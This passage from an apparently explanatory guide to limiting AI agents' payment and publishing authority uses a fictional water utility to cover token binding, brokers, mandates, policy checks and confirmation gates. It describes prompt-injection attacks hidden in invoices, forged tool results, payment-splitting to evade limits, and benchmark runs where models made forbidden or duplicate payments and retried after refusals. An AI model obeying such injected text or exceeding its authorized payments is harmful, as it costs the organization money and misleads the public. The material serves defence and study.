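The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one to itself. When it asks for a token, the token service puts a digest of the public key into the token. With each payment request, the agent sends the public key and a short signed proof, which contains the type and address of the request, the time and a one-time number. The broker accepts the request only if both of these hold:

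Hash(public key) = digest in the token

Verify(public key, proof, signature) = true

A thief who finds the token in a log file can't sign the proof with the agent's key. If the thief signs with another key, the signature is valid but the digest doesn't match. Resending a copy of the whole request, including the proof, also fails because the broker has already recorded the one-time number. Mutual TLS gives similar protection by binding the token to a certificate that the agent must present when it opens the connection.

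Binding fails if the thief can also take over the agent's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) tested this in *Delegation Without Trust* on a system they had built, and a stolen token worked once the attacker could also present the victim's identity. The utility should therefore keep the private key in a chip or a separate process that signs but never releases the key. An attacker who controls the agent could still request signatures while that control lasts. Binding also doesn't help if the agent is fooled into acting on a deceptive invoice, because the agent then signs with its own key.

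### Workload identity in place of stored keys

The agent also needs to prove its identity to the token service. If it used a stored password, a thief could copy that instead. *Workload identity* avoids this by recognizing a running program from properties that the machine can check.

The best-known standard is SPIFFE, with SPIRE as its reference software. As Otsuka and colleagues describe, SPIRE runs a small program on each machine. When the payment agent requests an identity, the program checks properties such as the system account the agent runs under, the digest of its software image and the cloud provider's data about the machine. If these match what the organization registered, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate. A hostile program on the same machine can't get the agent's certificate just by requesting it, because its properties don't match. The payments company Block already uses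 this arrangement with OAuth.

Workload identity can also replace stored publishing keys, as in npm's trusted publishing. The platform that runs a release job gives it a signed statement naming the project and the job, and the registry checks this against the publisher it has on file before issuing a credential. This leaves no lasting key in the job's settings for an intruder to find, but the publisher must also cancel any older tokens, which Cline failed to do.

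The utility could use the same approach for the program that publishes notices on its website. The web server would accept notices only from the reviewed version of that program, running on the registered machine. But workload identity establishes only which program is running. If an intruder alters what the approved program reads, the server would still accept the resulting false notice, because the program's certificate is genuine.

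### Brokers that keep the credential

An outside service such as a bank or a social network may accept only its own key or password. The utility can keep that credential in a *broker*, which Otsuka and colleagues call a token vault. The agent sends the broker a handle, which is a reference to the credential. The broker either calls the service itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call.

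The agent never has the bank key, so hidden text in an invoice cannot make the agent reveal it. The utility can revoke the agent's access to the broker without interrupting other programs that use the same key. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes several systems of this kind. One of them, MiniScope, handles requests throughout a session without exposing any reusable credential to the agent.

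A broker that carried out every request would be another confused deputy. The utility's payment broker therefore has to check the token's limits and keep count of the day's payments, which makes it a natural place for the policy check. It is also an attractive target, because an intruder who takes it over gets every credential it holds. Using separate brokers for payments and publishing would limit the damage.

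The agent must also be unable to bypass the broker. NIST warns that agents given a broad goal may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. If someone left an old bank key in a configuration file the agent can read, the broker would protect very little.

### How much a short lifetime helps

A 90-day key is valid for 12,960 times as long as a ten-minute token:

(90 × 24 × 60) ÷ 10 = 12,960

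A thief who copies a 90-day key and a ten-minute token halfway through their lifetimes has 45 days to use the key and five minutes to use the token.

The possible loss falls by much less than this ratio. Suppose the bank enforces the utility's limit of 20,000 euros a day and nobody notices the theft. A thief with the 90-day key could take up to 1.8 million euros. A thief with the ten-minute token could still take 20,000 euros, because four payments of 5,000 euros need only seconds. The maximum loss is therefore about 90 times smaller, or about 45 times smaller if the ten minutes include midnight, because the thief could then take 40,000 euros.

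Narrowing a credential's scope can limit the damage from theft more than shortening its lifetime. If the broker pays only the verified accounts of approved suppliers, a thief with the token can't send money to their own account. If the token covers only payments, the thief can't publish anything with it. Short lifetimes help most when credentials leak into logs and backups, where a thief may not find them until days later.

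### Attenuation along a chain of agents

When an agent hands part of its job to another agent, attenuation requires the authority that goes with it to narrow or stay the same. If A₀ is the principal's authority and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are what three successive agents receive, the rule is

A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

where ⊆ means "is a subset of". A token service can enforce the rule by granting only the overlap between what the delegating agent has and what the next agent requests, written here as R:

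Aᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢ ∩ Rᵢ₊₁

Suppose the utility's payment agent starts a batch agent for the three suppliers whose bills are due, and the batch agent starts an invoice reader. Counting all of each agent's tokens together, the authority might shrink like this:

| Holder | May read | May pay | Most per payment | Until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager (A₀) | All invoices | 40 approved suppliers | 25,000 euros | End of the month |
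| Payment agent (A₁) | All invoices | 40 approved suppliers | 5,000 euros | 10:10 |
| Batch agent (A₂) | Invoices from suppliers 9, 23 and 31 | Suppliers 9, 23 and 31 | 5,000 euros | 10:10 |
| Invoice reader (A₃) | Invoice 5521 | Nobody | None | 10:05 |

If hidden text in invoice 5521 makes the reader request a payment of 4,000 euros to supplier 31, the token service refuses. The batch agent could make that payment, but A₃ contains no payments, so it does not overlap with the request. The rule would also have stopped the payment in the example from Surapani and colleagues, where an agent passed on a task without its read-only restriction.

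The subset rule doesn't limit total spending. The payment agent may spend 20,000 euros a day. If it starts three batch agents with a limit of 20,000 each, every limit complies with the rule, but together they could spend 60,000. The broker needs to keep one running total for all tokens derived from the same grant. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks such budgets, but its guarantee assumes that the system admits requests one at a time. Otherwise, it could approve two simultaneous requests against the same 5,000 euros.

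Asking the token service for a new token at every step takes a little time and requires a connection. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let a holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. The issuer computes a code from a secret key and the token's identifier. Anyone who adds a restriction then computes a new code from the previous one:

codeᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(codeᵢ, restrictionᵢ₊₁)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The next agent receives the list of restrictions and only the newest code. It can add another restriction, but it can't remove one, because it would need an earlier code that it can't recover. The issuer checks the token by recomputing the series of codes from the secret key.

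Withdrawing authority is also more complicated in a chain. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can keep working after the agent that started it changes its plan. Several agents may also share a sub-agent, and cancelling one agent's delegation shouldn't disable the sub-agent for the others. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called VERA, which records delegations as links in a network. When someone cancels a link, a shared sub-agent keeps its access as long as another valid path of authorization leads to it.

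### Chains that cross organizations

Inside the utility, one token service issues every token and one list defines every scope. This changes if the utility's ordering agent passes a job to a contractor's agent, which then orders a pump from a manufacturer. The manufacturer receives a token from a contractor it knows and a claim that a utility it doesn't know authorized the order.

Otsuka and colleagues explain that the manufacturer can't verify the claim because it has no reason to trust the utility's token service and no way to establish that the earlier delegations were legitimate. The companies also don't share a vocabulary for scopes. If the utility granted "orders:create" and the contractor's token contains "procurement.write", the manufacturer's software can't determine whether the second is a subset of the first.

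Token exchange allows a token to contain a nested list of earlier agents. But token exchange has no common rules for preserving and validating that list over successive exchanges, according to *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026). The draft defines six sets of rules, which differ partly in how much of the chain the recipient sees. A contractor may not want to show a manufacturer its internal agents, but if it hides them, the manufacturer can't check the delegations involving them.

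Another draft, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), would standardize how tokens represent the agent and the person it acts for, which systems now do inconsistently. However, it leaves each deployment to decide whether a given agent may act for a given person. Two companies could therefore read each other's tokens correctly and still disagree about who has authority.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that tokens suit such chains at all. A token's contents don't change after it is issued, but an agent may discover new tools and partners partway through a job. They propose treating each delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", and evaluating the chain of contracts each time an agent acts. This copes better with changing circumstances, but every service has to consult an up-to-date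 record of the delegations, which is much easier to arrange in one company than among three.

The standards are still unsettled. In *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, Flanagan (2026) found that two of the competing proposals were independent but had the same name, AAuth. A third, AIMS, is in a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains internet standards. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that today's frameworks handle simple agent scenarios, and it treats delegated authority as a longer-term question.

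For now, the utility would do best to keep each delegation chain within its own organization. It can sign the order it sends to the contractor, who then has to verify only the utility's signature and not the delegations behind it.

### What the 2026 gap analysis tested

Dantuluri and Sundi examined how far existing software and standards limit an agent that an attacker completely controls. They considered attackers who steal a token, obtain extra permissions, take over a sub-agent, or misuse the authority the agent already has. From these threats they derived eight requirements, including attenuation, tokens that only their rightful holder can use, and access decisions made outside the model.

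They examined three toolkits for building agents, running LangGraph with a script in place of the model and inspecting the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. They also read the authorization rules in the specification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. In their default settings, the three toolkits met none of the eight requirements. MCP met some of them, because it ties each token to one server and supports short token lifetimes, but it doesn't narrow authority when one agent passes it to another.

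None of the nine standards the researchers compared met all eight requirements either. They acknowledge that these ratings depend on how they read each specification, and their two ratings of MCP disagree on three of the eight requirements. The finding about the toolkits is better supported, since other researchers audited LangChain and LangGraph and also found that neither checks individual calls by default. None of the toolkits claims to be an authorization system, so a developer who uses one has to add the limits.

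Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker of about 160 lines that combines several of the standards. It blocked the scenarios for all four threats, blocked 11 attacks on its own design, and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions through the broker, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed each other an unrestricted token.

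The last comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers gave the unrestricted token access to everything. A broker that enforces a narrow scope will always beat that baseline, and the gap will grow if the test contains more actions. The forgery result is also to be expected from sound cryptography. The test does show that such checks are fast, taking about 2.6 millionths of a second each. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. They haven't released the broker's code, connected it to the toolkits or tested it with a live model.

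Their experiment also couldn't show how well organizations configure these systems. They cite a measurement of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet, of which more than 40 percent offered tools without authentication. All 119 OAuth-enabled servers that those researchers tested had at least one flaw. An organization that connects its agent to an outside tool should therefore test the tool's login rather than rely on documentation that says it uses OAuth.

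### Authenticated delegation and the NIST project

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending OAuth and its login standard, OpenID Connect, with credentials made for agents. One token identifies the user, a second identifies the agent and describes its properties, and a third, the delegation token, links the two and specifies what the agent may do for the user. A service can then check who the user is, which agent is calling and what the user has authorized it to do.

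South and colleagues also suggested turning a user's ordinary-language instructions into structured permissions that a person can review. At the utility, "let the agent handle routine bills" might become a list of suppliers, a spending limit and an expiry date. A language model could draft these permissions, but the finance manager should read them before signing, because any error would change what the agent is allowed to do. Ibrahim and Li see an advantage in delegation tokens because companies can reuse their existing identity systems. But the receiving service must still trust whoever issued the tokens, and establishing that trust between organizations is the unsolved problem.

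NIST may eventually provide a tested example. Booth and colleagues proposed in a February 2026 concept paper to build one in NIST's laboratories from commercially available products and publish a guide to it. The project would link each agent to a particular user, manage its permissions, log its actions and trace the data that influenced them. It would at first exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it would cover the utility's own payment agent but not a stranger's agent that contacts the utility.

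The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a November talk (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In that listing, the demonstration was still "planned". The NCCoE now publishes material in stages and reviews feedback as it arrives. In September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a blog post on the principles of agent identity systems (Booth, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, 2026). The utility can use the token guidelines today, but NIST has not yet published a complete design for an agent that pays bills.

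### Permission to act and a request to act

All of these tools establish what an agent may do, but not whether its principal asked for a particular act. Suppose hidden text leads the utility's payment agent to order an extra payment of 4,900 euros to supplier 9. A broker that checks only the token will make the payment, because the token is genuine, the agent signed with its own key, the amount is under the limit, and each delegation was narrower than the one before.

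Otsuka and colleagues regard this as a gap in every current mechanism. They argue that a credential can authenticate the running program but not the intent behind its next action. A hidden instruction can change that intent moments after a successful login.

Like David C, Dantuluri and Sundi plan for an attacker who controls the model and limit the damage. At the utility, the daily limit caps the loss, and the money can go only to suppliers that the utility knows and can ask for a refund. The log would show the manager, the agent and the token's identifier, which an investigator could use to find the standing instruction and the time of the exchange. If the agent had used a shared password, the utility would have had no daily limit and no such record.

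Limiting credentials gives weaker protection for public statements, because spending limits don't cover them. The utility can refuse to let the agent publish anything about water quality, but a token for ordinary service notices would still let it publish a false notice that a district will have no water for two days. Residents would act on the notice before anyone checked a log.

The log also proves only that the finance manager delegated payments to the agent, not that the manager wanted the extra 4,900 euros to go to supplier 9. To prove that, the utility would need a *mandate*, a signed record of what the manager approved for that transaction.

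## Checking each payment, signature or post before it takes effect

A mandate protects an organization's money only if a program reads the mandate before the payment goes out. This program, the policy check, sits between the model's request and the tool that would execute it. At the fictional water utility, the policy check runs inside the payment broker.

The check compares the fields of the request, such as the bank account, the amount and the invoice number, with records that the agent can't edit, including the supplier file and the list of payments already made that day. It doesn't read the conversation, the invoice's wording or the model's reasons. An attacker might persuade the model that the finance manager is stranded abroad and needs 4,000 euros, but the check receives only an account number and an amount, and it blocks the payment if the account isn't in the supplier file.

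This works only if the agent can't bypass the broker or edit the records.

### APort Vault

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) measured how much protection such a check adds beyond a model's own refusals. It used attacks from a public contest with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to persuade a payment agent at a simulated bank to pay recipients that its rules forbade. The contest's 1,128 sessions produced 4,371 usable attacks, nearly all in one week of March 2026.

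Uchibeke replayed the attacks against 14 models from eight developers, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, completing about 226,000 runs. In one version, the model received only the attacker's final message, and in another it received the whole series of messages. Each version ran with and without a policy check, which compared every transfer request with a "passport" listing what the agent could do. The contest had five levels with different passports, and Uchibeke replayed each attack only at the level it was written for.

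| Level | Whom the agent may pay | Forbidden payments without the check | Forbidden payments with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone, up to $50,000 | Not counted, since any recipient is allowed | Not counted |
| 2 to 4 | One to three listed recipients, up to between $500 and $2,500 | 140 of 76,842 runs | 0 of 69,297 runs |
| 5 | Nobody | 5,362 of 22,320 runs | 0 of 20,109 runs |

Levels 2 to 4 give the useful comparison, because the agent's instructions at level 5 included an order to call the payment tool and an assurance that a guard would intercept the call. The high number without the check at that level therefore doesn't show that the models were easy to deceive. The totals differ between the columns because some runs with the check never finished. Across the 68,970 combinations of model and attack at levels 2 to 4 that finished both with and without the check, the models made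 105 forbidden payments without it and none with it.

As with the browser test of Opus 5, zero failures doesn't prove a failure rate of zero. If each attacker's session had a probability *p* of producing a forbidden payment despite the check, the chance of seeing none in the 790 sessions at these levels would be

(1 − p)⁷⁹⁰

This probability falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 ÷ 790, or 0.38 percent, which is the upper bound that Uchibeke reports. Dividing by the 69,297 runs instead would give a much lower bound of 0.0043 percent, but those runs aren't independent. Without the check, all 140 forbidden payments came from 24 sessions, and one session accounted for 67 of them.

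The bound probably matters less than how the check works. Code that compares a recipient with a list gives the same answer however many people attack it, so the zero mainly shows that these attacks found no bug in this code. It is no guide to how often an organization will write the wrong list or leave a way around the check.

One group of attacks shows the benefit of a check that ignores the conversation. In 103 attempts, the attacker's message contained a forged result from the bank's tool for verifying recipients. Seven of the models fell for it at least once, and without the check these attempts produced 112 of the 140 forbidden payments. With the check they produced none, because the recipient still wasn't on the list.

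Uchibeke designed, ran and analysed the benchmark, and also founded APort Technologies, which makes the product tested. The result depends on which transfers were executed, not on anyone's judgement, and most of the data is public, so others can recount it. The version tested was slightly stricter at level 4 than the published one.

Five of the 14 models made no forbidden payments at levels 2 to 4 even without the check. The check is still worth using with these models, because it takes only about a twentieth of a second and so few attackers succeeded that a handful of new successful ones could change the ranking.

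In the same experiment, the check verified where the money was going, but not that the bank's customer had asked for the payment. With the check in place at levels 2 to 4, 25,370 runs still ended in a successful payment, and all of them began with an attacker's message. The check refused only 187 of 25,640 transfer requests, with 148 of those refusals due to the recipient. Nearly all the payments were at level 4, where the agent's instructions allowed documented transfers to one approved address. A contestant gains little by sending money to someone else's approved account, but a supplier whose own account is approved could gain a lot by getting paid twice.

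### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

A mandate addresses this by tying the principal's approval to the content of the transaction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol defines two, as AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out. A checkout mandate authorizes the purchase and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate authorizes the payment and goes to the company that supplies the card or account, and to the merchant's payment processor. When the buyer is present, a purchase works like this:

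1. The merchant signs a file, called the checkout, that contains the final order.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, each tied to a digest of that file.
3. A screen that no language model controls shows the order to the buyer, who approves it and signs both mandates.
4. The account provider verifies the payment mandate and releases a payment credential.
5. The merchant recomputes the digest and completes the sale only if it matches:

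Hash(checkout signed by the merchant) = digest in the checkout mandate

If a hostile web page leads the agent to swap the item or raise the price after the buyer has signed, the digests won't match and the merchant will refuse the order. Every participant must verify mandates in ordinary code, even if it uses a language model for other work. UCP, a commerce protocol designed to work with these mandates, specifies exactly how both sides must format the order before hashing it.

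Buyers often want an agent to act while they are away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. To allow this, the buyer signs an *open* mandate, which contains conditions instead of a finished order and names the agent's public key so that no other agent can use the mandate. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a *closed* mandate for that order. The merchant and the account provider receive both mandates and check that the order meets the conditions. A merchant who is unsure what the buyer wants can require the buyer to come back and confirm.

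The finance manager's standing instruction at the utility is in effect an open mandate. It would block the extra payment of 4,900 euros to supplier 9 if no invoice matched it, but only a separate signature would prove that the manager wanted a particular payment.

The protocol also relies on the agent to prevent several purchases under one open mandate. It forbids presenting another purchase until the agent has received a rejection for the last one, but an attacker who controls the agent can ignore that rule. The utility's broker should therefore keep its own record of the payments already made under each mandate. It would also have to compute the digests from its own copy of each invoice, because a supplier who emails a PDF doesn't sign a checkout file.

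### A guard that checks the outcome

The result of a payment can change between the check and the payment. This is a serious problem on blockchains, where a trader can move a price, or a token's owner can raise its transfer fee, after a wallet checks a transaction but before the network executes it. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) calls this "state drift" and describes a guard against it. The guard holds the signing key, so the agent can propose transactions but can't sign them.

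For each proposal, the guard runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records what it would do to the wallet. A program called a solver then either finds a price within half a percent of the current one at which the transaction would break the owner's rules on losses, or proves that no such price exists. If none exists, the guard works out conditions that guarantee an acceptable result, such as the minimum amounts that the wallet must hold afterwards and the payee must receive. The wallet executes the transaction together with these conditions and cancels all of it if any of them fails.

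Ghosh tested the guard on 260 scripted scenarios. It prevented harm in 131 of the 140 harmful ones (94 percent) and let 117 of the 120 harmless ones through. A fixed list of permitted contracts and recipients prevented harm in 71 percent of the harmful scenarios, and the guard without its final conditions did so in 58 percent. In 50 scenarios, the attacker changed something after the check but made no profit in any of them against the full guard.

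A much smaller trial used live models in 20 episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and a Claude Haiku model each attempted ten tasks, six of which contained planted instructions. Most of the injections failed before they reached the guard, but both models proposed a deposit into a fake service for moving money between blockchains, which the guard blocked. Twenty episodes are too few to estimate a success rate, and Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios. An audit of the first draft found that the guard counted the amount sent as the amount paid, so an attacker could divert part of a payment as a "fee" without the guard treating it as a loss.

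Ghosh also had a language model review transactions in about half of the scenarios. The model prevented 58 percent of the attacks, compared with 93 percent for the guard. In one type of attack, the attacker replaced a contract's code after the check. The model approved two of five such transactions when it saw only their descriptions, and all five when it also saw a simulation, which looked clean because it ran before the code was replaced.

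A bank transfer in euros has no fluctuating price, but the supplier file can change while the payment waits in a queue. The utility's broker should check the account number against the file again just before it sends the instruction.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

Policy checks also limit the damage from errors that no attacker caused. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected 72 incidents in which AI agents caused real-world harm, and 62 of them had no attacker.

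One of the most expensive cases involved Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent built by Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee and former head of AI at Cline. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* recounts that Pash gave the agent a cryptocurrency wallet with $50,000 in February 2026 and told it to make a million. Strangers created a token named after the agent and sent it 5 percent of the supply. The agent regularly gave small amounts of this token to people on X who asked for help.

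On February 22, a user asked an AI agent for about $300 worth of cryptocurrency to treat an uncle who had supposedly caught tetanus from a lobster. The agent meant to send roughly that much but sent its entire holding, about 52 million tokens. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000, while the agent put the figure at a quarter of a million in a post that ForkLog quotes. The recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for roughly $40,000.

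The OECD attributes the transfer to a misread request, but Pash gives a more specific explanation. The agent's session had crashed, and after the restart it had no record of the tokens it already owned. It bought a small amount to give away, checked its balance, mistook all 52 million tokens for the new purchase and sent them. The user's story may have been a lie, but the user had asked for only a small sum.

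A $500 limit on each gift would have blocked the transfer, whatever the agent believed about its wallet. A list of approved recipients would have been useless, since the agent was supposed to give tokens to strangers. The limit would have to be in dollars, using a price from a source the agent can't influence, because a limit on the number of tokens would allow more valuable gifts as the token's price rose. There would also have to be a daily limit, or the agent could give away $500 over and over.

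When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident in a simulation, the older Llama-3.1-8B repeated the mistake, but five current models didn't. Better models will probably make fewer errors of this kind, but the cap would still apply if another crash erased a different fact, which could happen.

### Three payment requests at the utility

Suppose the utility's policy check allows a payment only if it meets all of these conditions:

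- The money goes to the verified bank account of one of the 40 approved suppliers.
- The invoice matches a purchase order, staff have confirmed the delivery, and the amount is no more than the order still has outstanding.
- The utility hasn't already paid the invoice.
- The amount is at most 5,000 euros.
- The day's payments, including this one, come to at most 20,000 euros.
- Payments to this supplier over seven days, including this one, come to at most 10,000 euros.

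The confirmed delivery matters because the agent both issues purchase orders and pays invoices. An attacker who controlled the agent could create an order and then pay a matching invoice. The agent can't fake the delivery confirmation, because that comes from the storekeeper who signs for deliveries.

Supplier 23, a known supplier, sends invoice 5521 for 3,180 euros. The broker pays it because the account is the one on file, the storekeeper has confirmed the delivery, the order has 3,180 euros outstanding, and the totals are within the limits.

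The other comparisons are still needed when the supplier is familiar. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) had 12 models buy data from simulated sellers. When a seller asked again for payment for something the agent had already bought, the agents paid in 52 of 108 cases. They also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the seller's list price. Results varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid all nine. (The researchers work for BlockRun, whose service connected the agents to the models.) At the utility, code would catch both repeat charges and inflated quotes. If supplier 23 sent the same bill again as invoice 5522, the invoice number would be new, but nothing would be outstanding on the order.

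**A changed bank account.** Supplier 9 sends an invoice for 2,400 euros with a note that it has changed banks. The delivery and the amount are correct, but the account on the invoice differs from the one on file, so the check holds the payment for a member of staff to review. The agent shouldn't pay the old account instead, because it may be closed. Blackburn and colleagues also refer payments with a changed destination to a person, even when the amount is well within the agent's limit.

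The hold adds little work for staff. If each of the 40 suppliers changed banks once every five years, staff would have to verify about eight new accounts a year. The hold may delay payment to a genuine supplier by a few days, but the utility can warn suppliers of this in advance.

The agent requests ten payments of 4,990 euros to supplier 31, or 49,900 euros in all. Each is below the limit for a single payment. With only the single-payment and daily limits, the agent could make four payments a day, worth 19,960 euros, and finish all ten on the third day. The seven-day limit stops the series after two payments, at 9,980 euros. An attacker could avoid the seven-day limit by spreading the payments over ten suppliers, but would still need ten confirmed deliveries.

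Attackers adapt to rules like these. Wang and colleagues tested lists, caps, restricted credentials and similar checks with five current models, and the agents caused harm in 26 of 730 sessions. When the researchers rewrote the attacks to get around the particular rule, on a smaller set of cases, the agents caused harm in 98 of 352. The rewritten attacks changed the form of an action but kept its effect, much as someone might split a large bill into small ones. Rules about totals are harder to get around than rules about single payments. In Ghosh's scenarios, all nine attacks that the guard failed to prevent were series of small losses, each within the rules. Only a $5,000 limit on the session total contained them, and it kept the attacker's gain below that amount.

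All ten requests could also arrive in the same second, so the check must reserve each amount before it considers the next request:

paid today + reserved + this payment ≤ 20,000 euros

If the bank doesn't answer, the reservation should stay in place until somebody has found out whether the money went.

Repeated refusals are a useful warning. At level 5 of APort Vault, models often tried again after a refusal, making 9,385 forbidden requests in 4,960 runs. The utility could suspend the agent's payments after three refusals in an hour and alert the finance office.

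The ten invoices may be genuine bills for a pump that supplier 31 delivered in parts. In that case, the check delays a legitimate payment until someone with enough authority signs for it. APort Vault contained no legitimate requests, so it doesn't measure how common such delays are. In Ghosh's test of longer sessions, the limit on total spending blocked nine of 200 harmless transactions because ordinary trading costs had used it up. Before switching its rules on, the utility could run them on last year's invoices and count how many they would have held.

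### Notices and other free text

Code can look up a payment's account number in a list, but a post saying "Tap water in the eastern district is unsafe" contains nothing it can check this way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) separates objective rules, which a program can verify, from subjective ones, which someone has to interpret. "Never send money to account 183509" is objective, while "Never publish a false statement" is subjective because a program would have to know what is true.

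Lists of banned words don't solve this, because if the utility blocked "contaminated", an attacker could write "please use bottled water until further notice". A second language model could review each notice and would catch some false ones, but an attacker can try to manipulate that model too. The practical approach is to turn as much of the text as possible into fields and to control who can release the rest. Structured data also helped when Hua and colleagues used code to check agents' records for broken rules. The code found a violation in 64 percent of the runs that contained one, and in 80 percent once the agents' software recorded approvals and other important facts in structured form instead of leaving them in the conversation.

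The utility can start by separating the right to draft from the right to publish. The agent's token only lets it save drafts. A small publishing program holds the credentials for the website and social media accounts, and it releases a draft only when one of the utility's rules allows it. An attacker who takes over the agent can then write a false draft but can't publish it directly.

Fixed templates let an agent publish routine notices without a person's approval. A water utility's template might read "No water in [street] from [time] until about [time]". The publishing program checks that the street is in the utility's register, that the outage lasts less than a day and that the engineers have an open repair job there. A false notice that a whole district will have no water for two days fails the last two checks, even if it names a registered street. The agent has no template for water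 quality, so it can't publish notices about that without a person's approval.

Anything outside a template needs an approval tied to a digest of exactly what the public will see:

Hash(text, images, links, channel, release time) = digest in the approval

The publishing program recomputes the digest just before release and refuses to publish the draft if the agent has changed even one word since the approver read it. An approval that refers only to "the notice about Mill Street" would cover whatever the draft later became. Wang and colleagues tested the same weakness with a tool whose description changed after a user had approved it. The agent caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digest that the software checked at every call. A digest of a link doesn't cover the contents of the linked page, so the program should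 accept links only to pages that the agent can't edit.

Rate limits and delays are weaker checks. A limit of three notices an hour prevents mass posting, but a single false warning can empty the shops of bottled water. A ten-minute delay gives the engineer on duty time to cancel a notice, but only if the engineer sees it. Both are still worth having for template notices that no one has approved.

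### Signed documents

An organization can use the same kind of digest for contracts and certificates, but the program that holds the signing key must receive the whole document, show it to the approver and compute the digest itself. If the program signed any digest the agent sent, it could sign a different contract from the one the approver read. A software publisher can apply the same rule to the file it releases.

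Code can check some fields in a contract, such as the other party, the price and the end date. But a clause on page 30 could commit the utility to unlimited liability without changing any of them. For routine purchases, the utility's lawyer can fix the wording once and leave blanks for the agent to fill in. The signing program then checks the agent's entries against the limits and compares a digest of the remaining text with that of the lawyer's version. If a supplier insists on its own contract, a person has to read it. Few contracts are too urgent to wait a day, so the utility can allow a long delay for them.

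### When a real emergency notice must go out

A water utility can't wait a day to warn people that their water is unsafe. When a laboratory finds bacteria at three in the morning, each control on publishing delays the warning, but the utility can reduce most of these delays by preparing.

| Control | Cost in an emergency | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rights to draft and publish | The notice waits until an approver wakes up | Two people on call who can each publish a warning |
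| Fixed templates | No template may fit, or staff may pick the wrong one | Separate templates for "boil", "do not drink" and "do not use" |
| Approval tied to the exact text | Correcting one street name requires a new approval | An approver who stays at the screen until the notice is right |
| Rate limit | Updates on several channels use up the allowance | No limit on notices that an authorized person has signed |
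| Delay before release | People drink the water for ten more minutes | No delay on notices that an authorized person has signed |

Sending the wrong template can do more harm than sending a notice late. Boiling kills bacteria but doesn't remove diesel, so a water utility whose only template tells people to boil their water might give harmful advice after a fuel spill. The people on call must therefore be able to write their own notice, which the publishing program releases once they have signed it.

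The exemptions from the rate limit and the delay must depend on who signed the notice, not on its content. If the program skipped the delay for any notice marked "urgent", an attacker would mark every notice urgent. With a rule based on the signature, the agent can prepare the warning and fill in the affected streets, but only the head of water quality or a deputy can send it immediately.

A warning needs only one signature, so the few keys that can sign one are the most dangerous in the organization. The publishing program should alert the other people on call as soon as a warning appears, so they can spot a false alarm quickly.

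## Asking a person to confirm

A *confirmation gate* holds an act until a person approves it. At the fictional water utility, the policy check already refers some acts to a person, including warnings about water quality, payments to changed bank accounts and contracts on a supplier's own terms. Setting up a gate means choosing which acts wait, who approves them, what the approver sees, and which channel carries the answer back.

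### Which acts should wait

An organization can sort acts by how hard they are to undo (reversibility), how many outsiders they affect (reach), and whether the agent has done the same thing before with the same party (novelty). A workable rule is to hold an act for a person to confirm if it is hard to undo and is also either new or far-reaching. At the utility, this rule would give these results.

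| Act | Reversibility | Reach | Novelty | Does it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying an approved supplier's matching invoice | Depends on a refund | One known company | Routine | No |
| Ordering the usual spare parts | The utility can cancel before delivery | One known company | Routine | No |
| Announcing a street outage from a template | The utility can correct it within minutes | A few streets | Routine | No |
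| Paying someone for the first time | The money may be gone the same day | One stranger | New | Yes |
| Signing a contract on the other party's terms | Binding, perhaps for years | One company | New | Yes |
| Warning people about their drinking water | Residents act on it at once | The whole region | Rare | Yes |

Software practitioners already use similar criteria. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how they make permission decisions, suggests showing in each permission prompt whether the user could recover from the action, and asking for extra confirmation if they couldn't. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets a coding agent work without permission prompts but checks each item himself when the work affects other teams.

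Suppose 12 of the utility's 400 daily acts have to wait. Most are first payments to new payees, such as farmers owed compensation for a dug-up field, and the rest are contracts and the occasional safety notice. If each approval takes 30 seconds, the daily workload is:

400 × 30 seconds = 12,000 seconds, or 3 hours 20 minutes

12 × 30 seconds = 360 seconds, or 6 minutes

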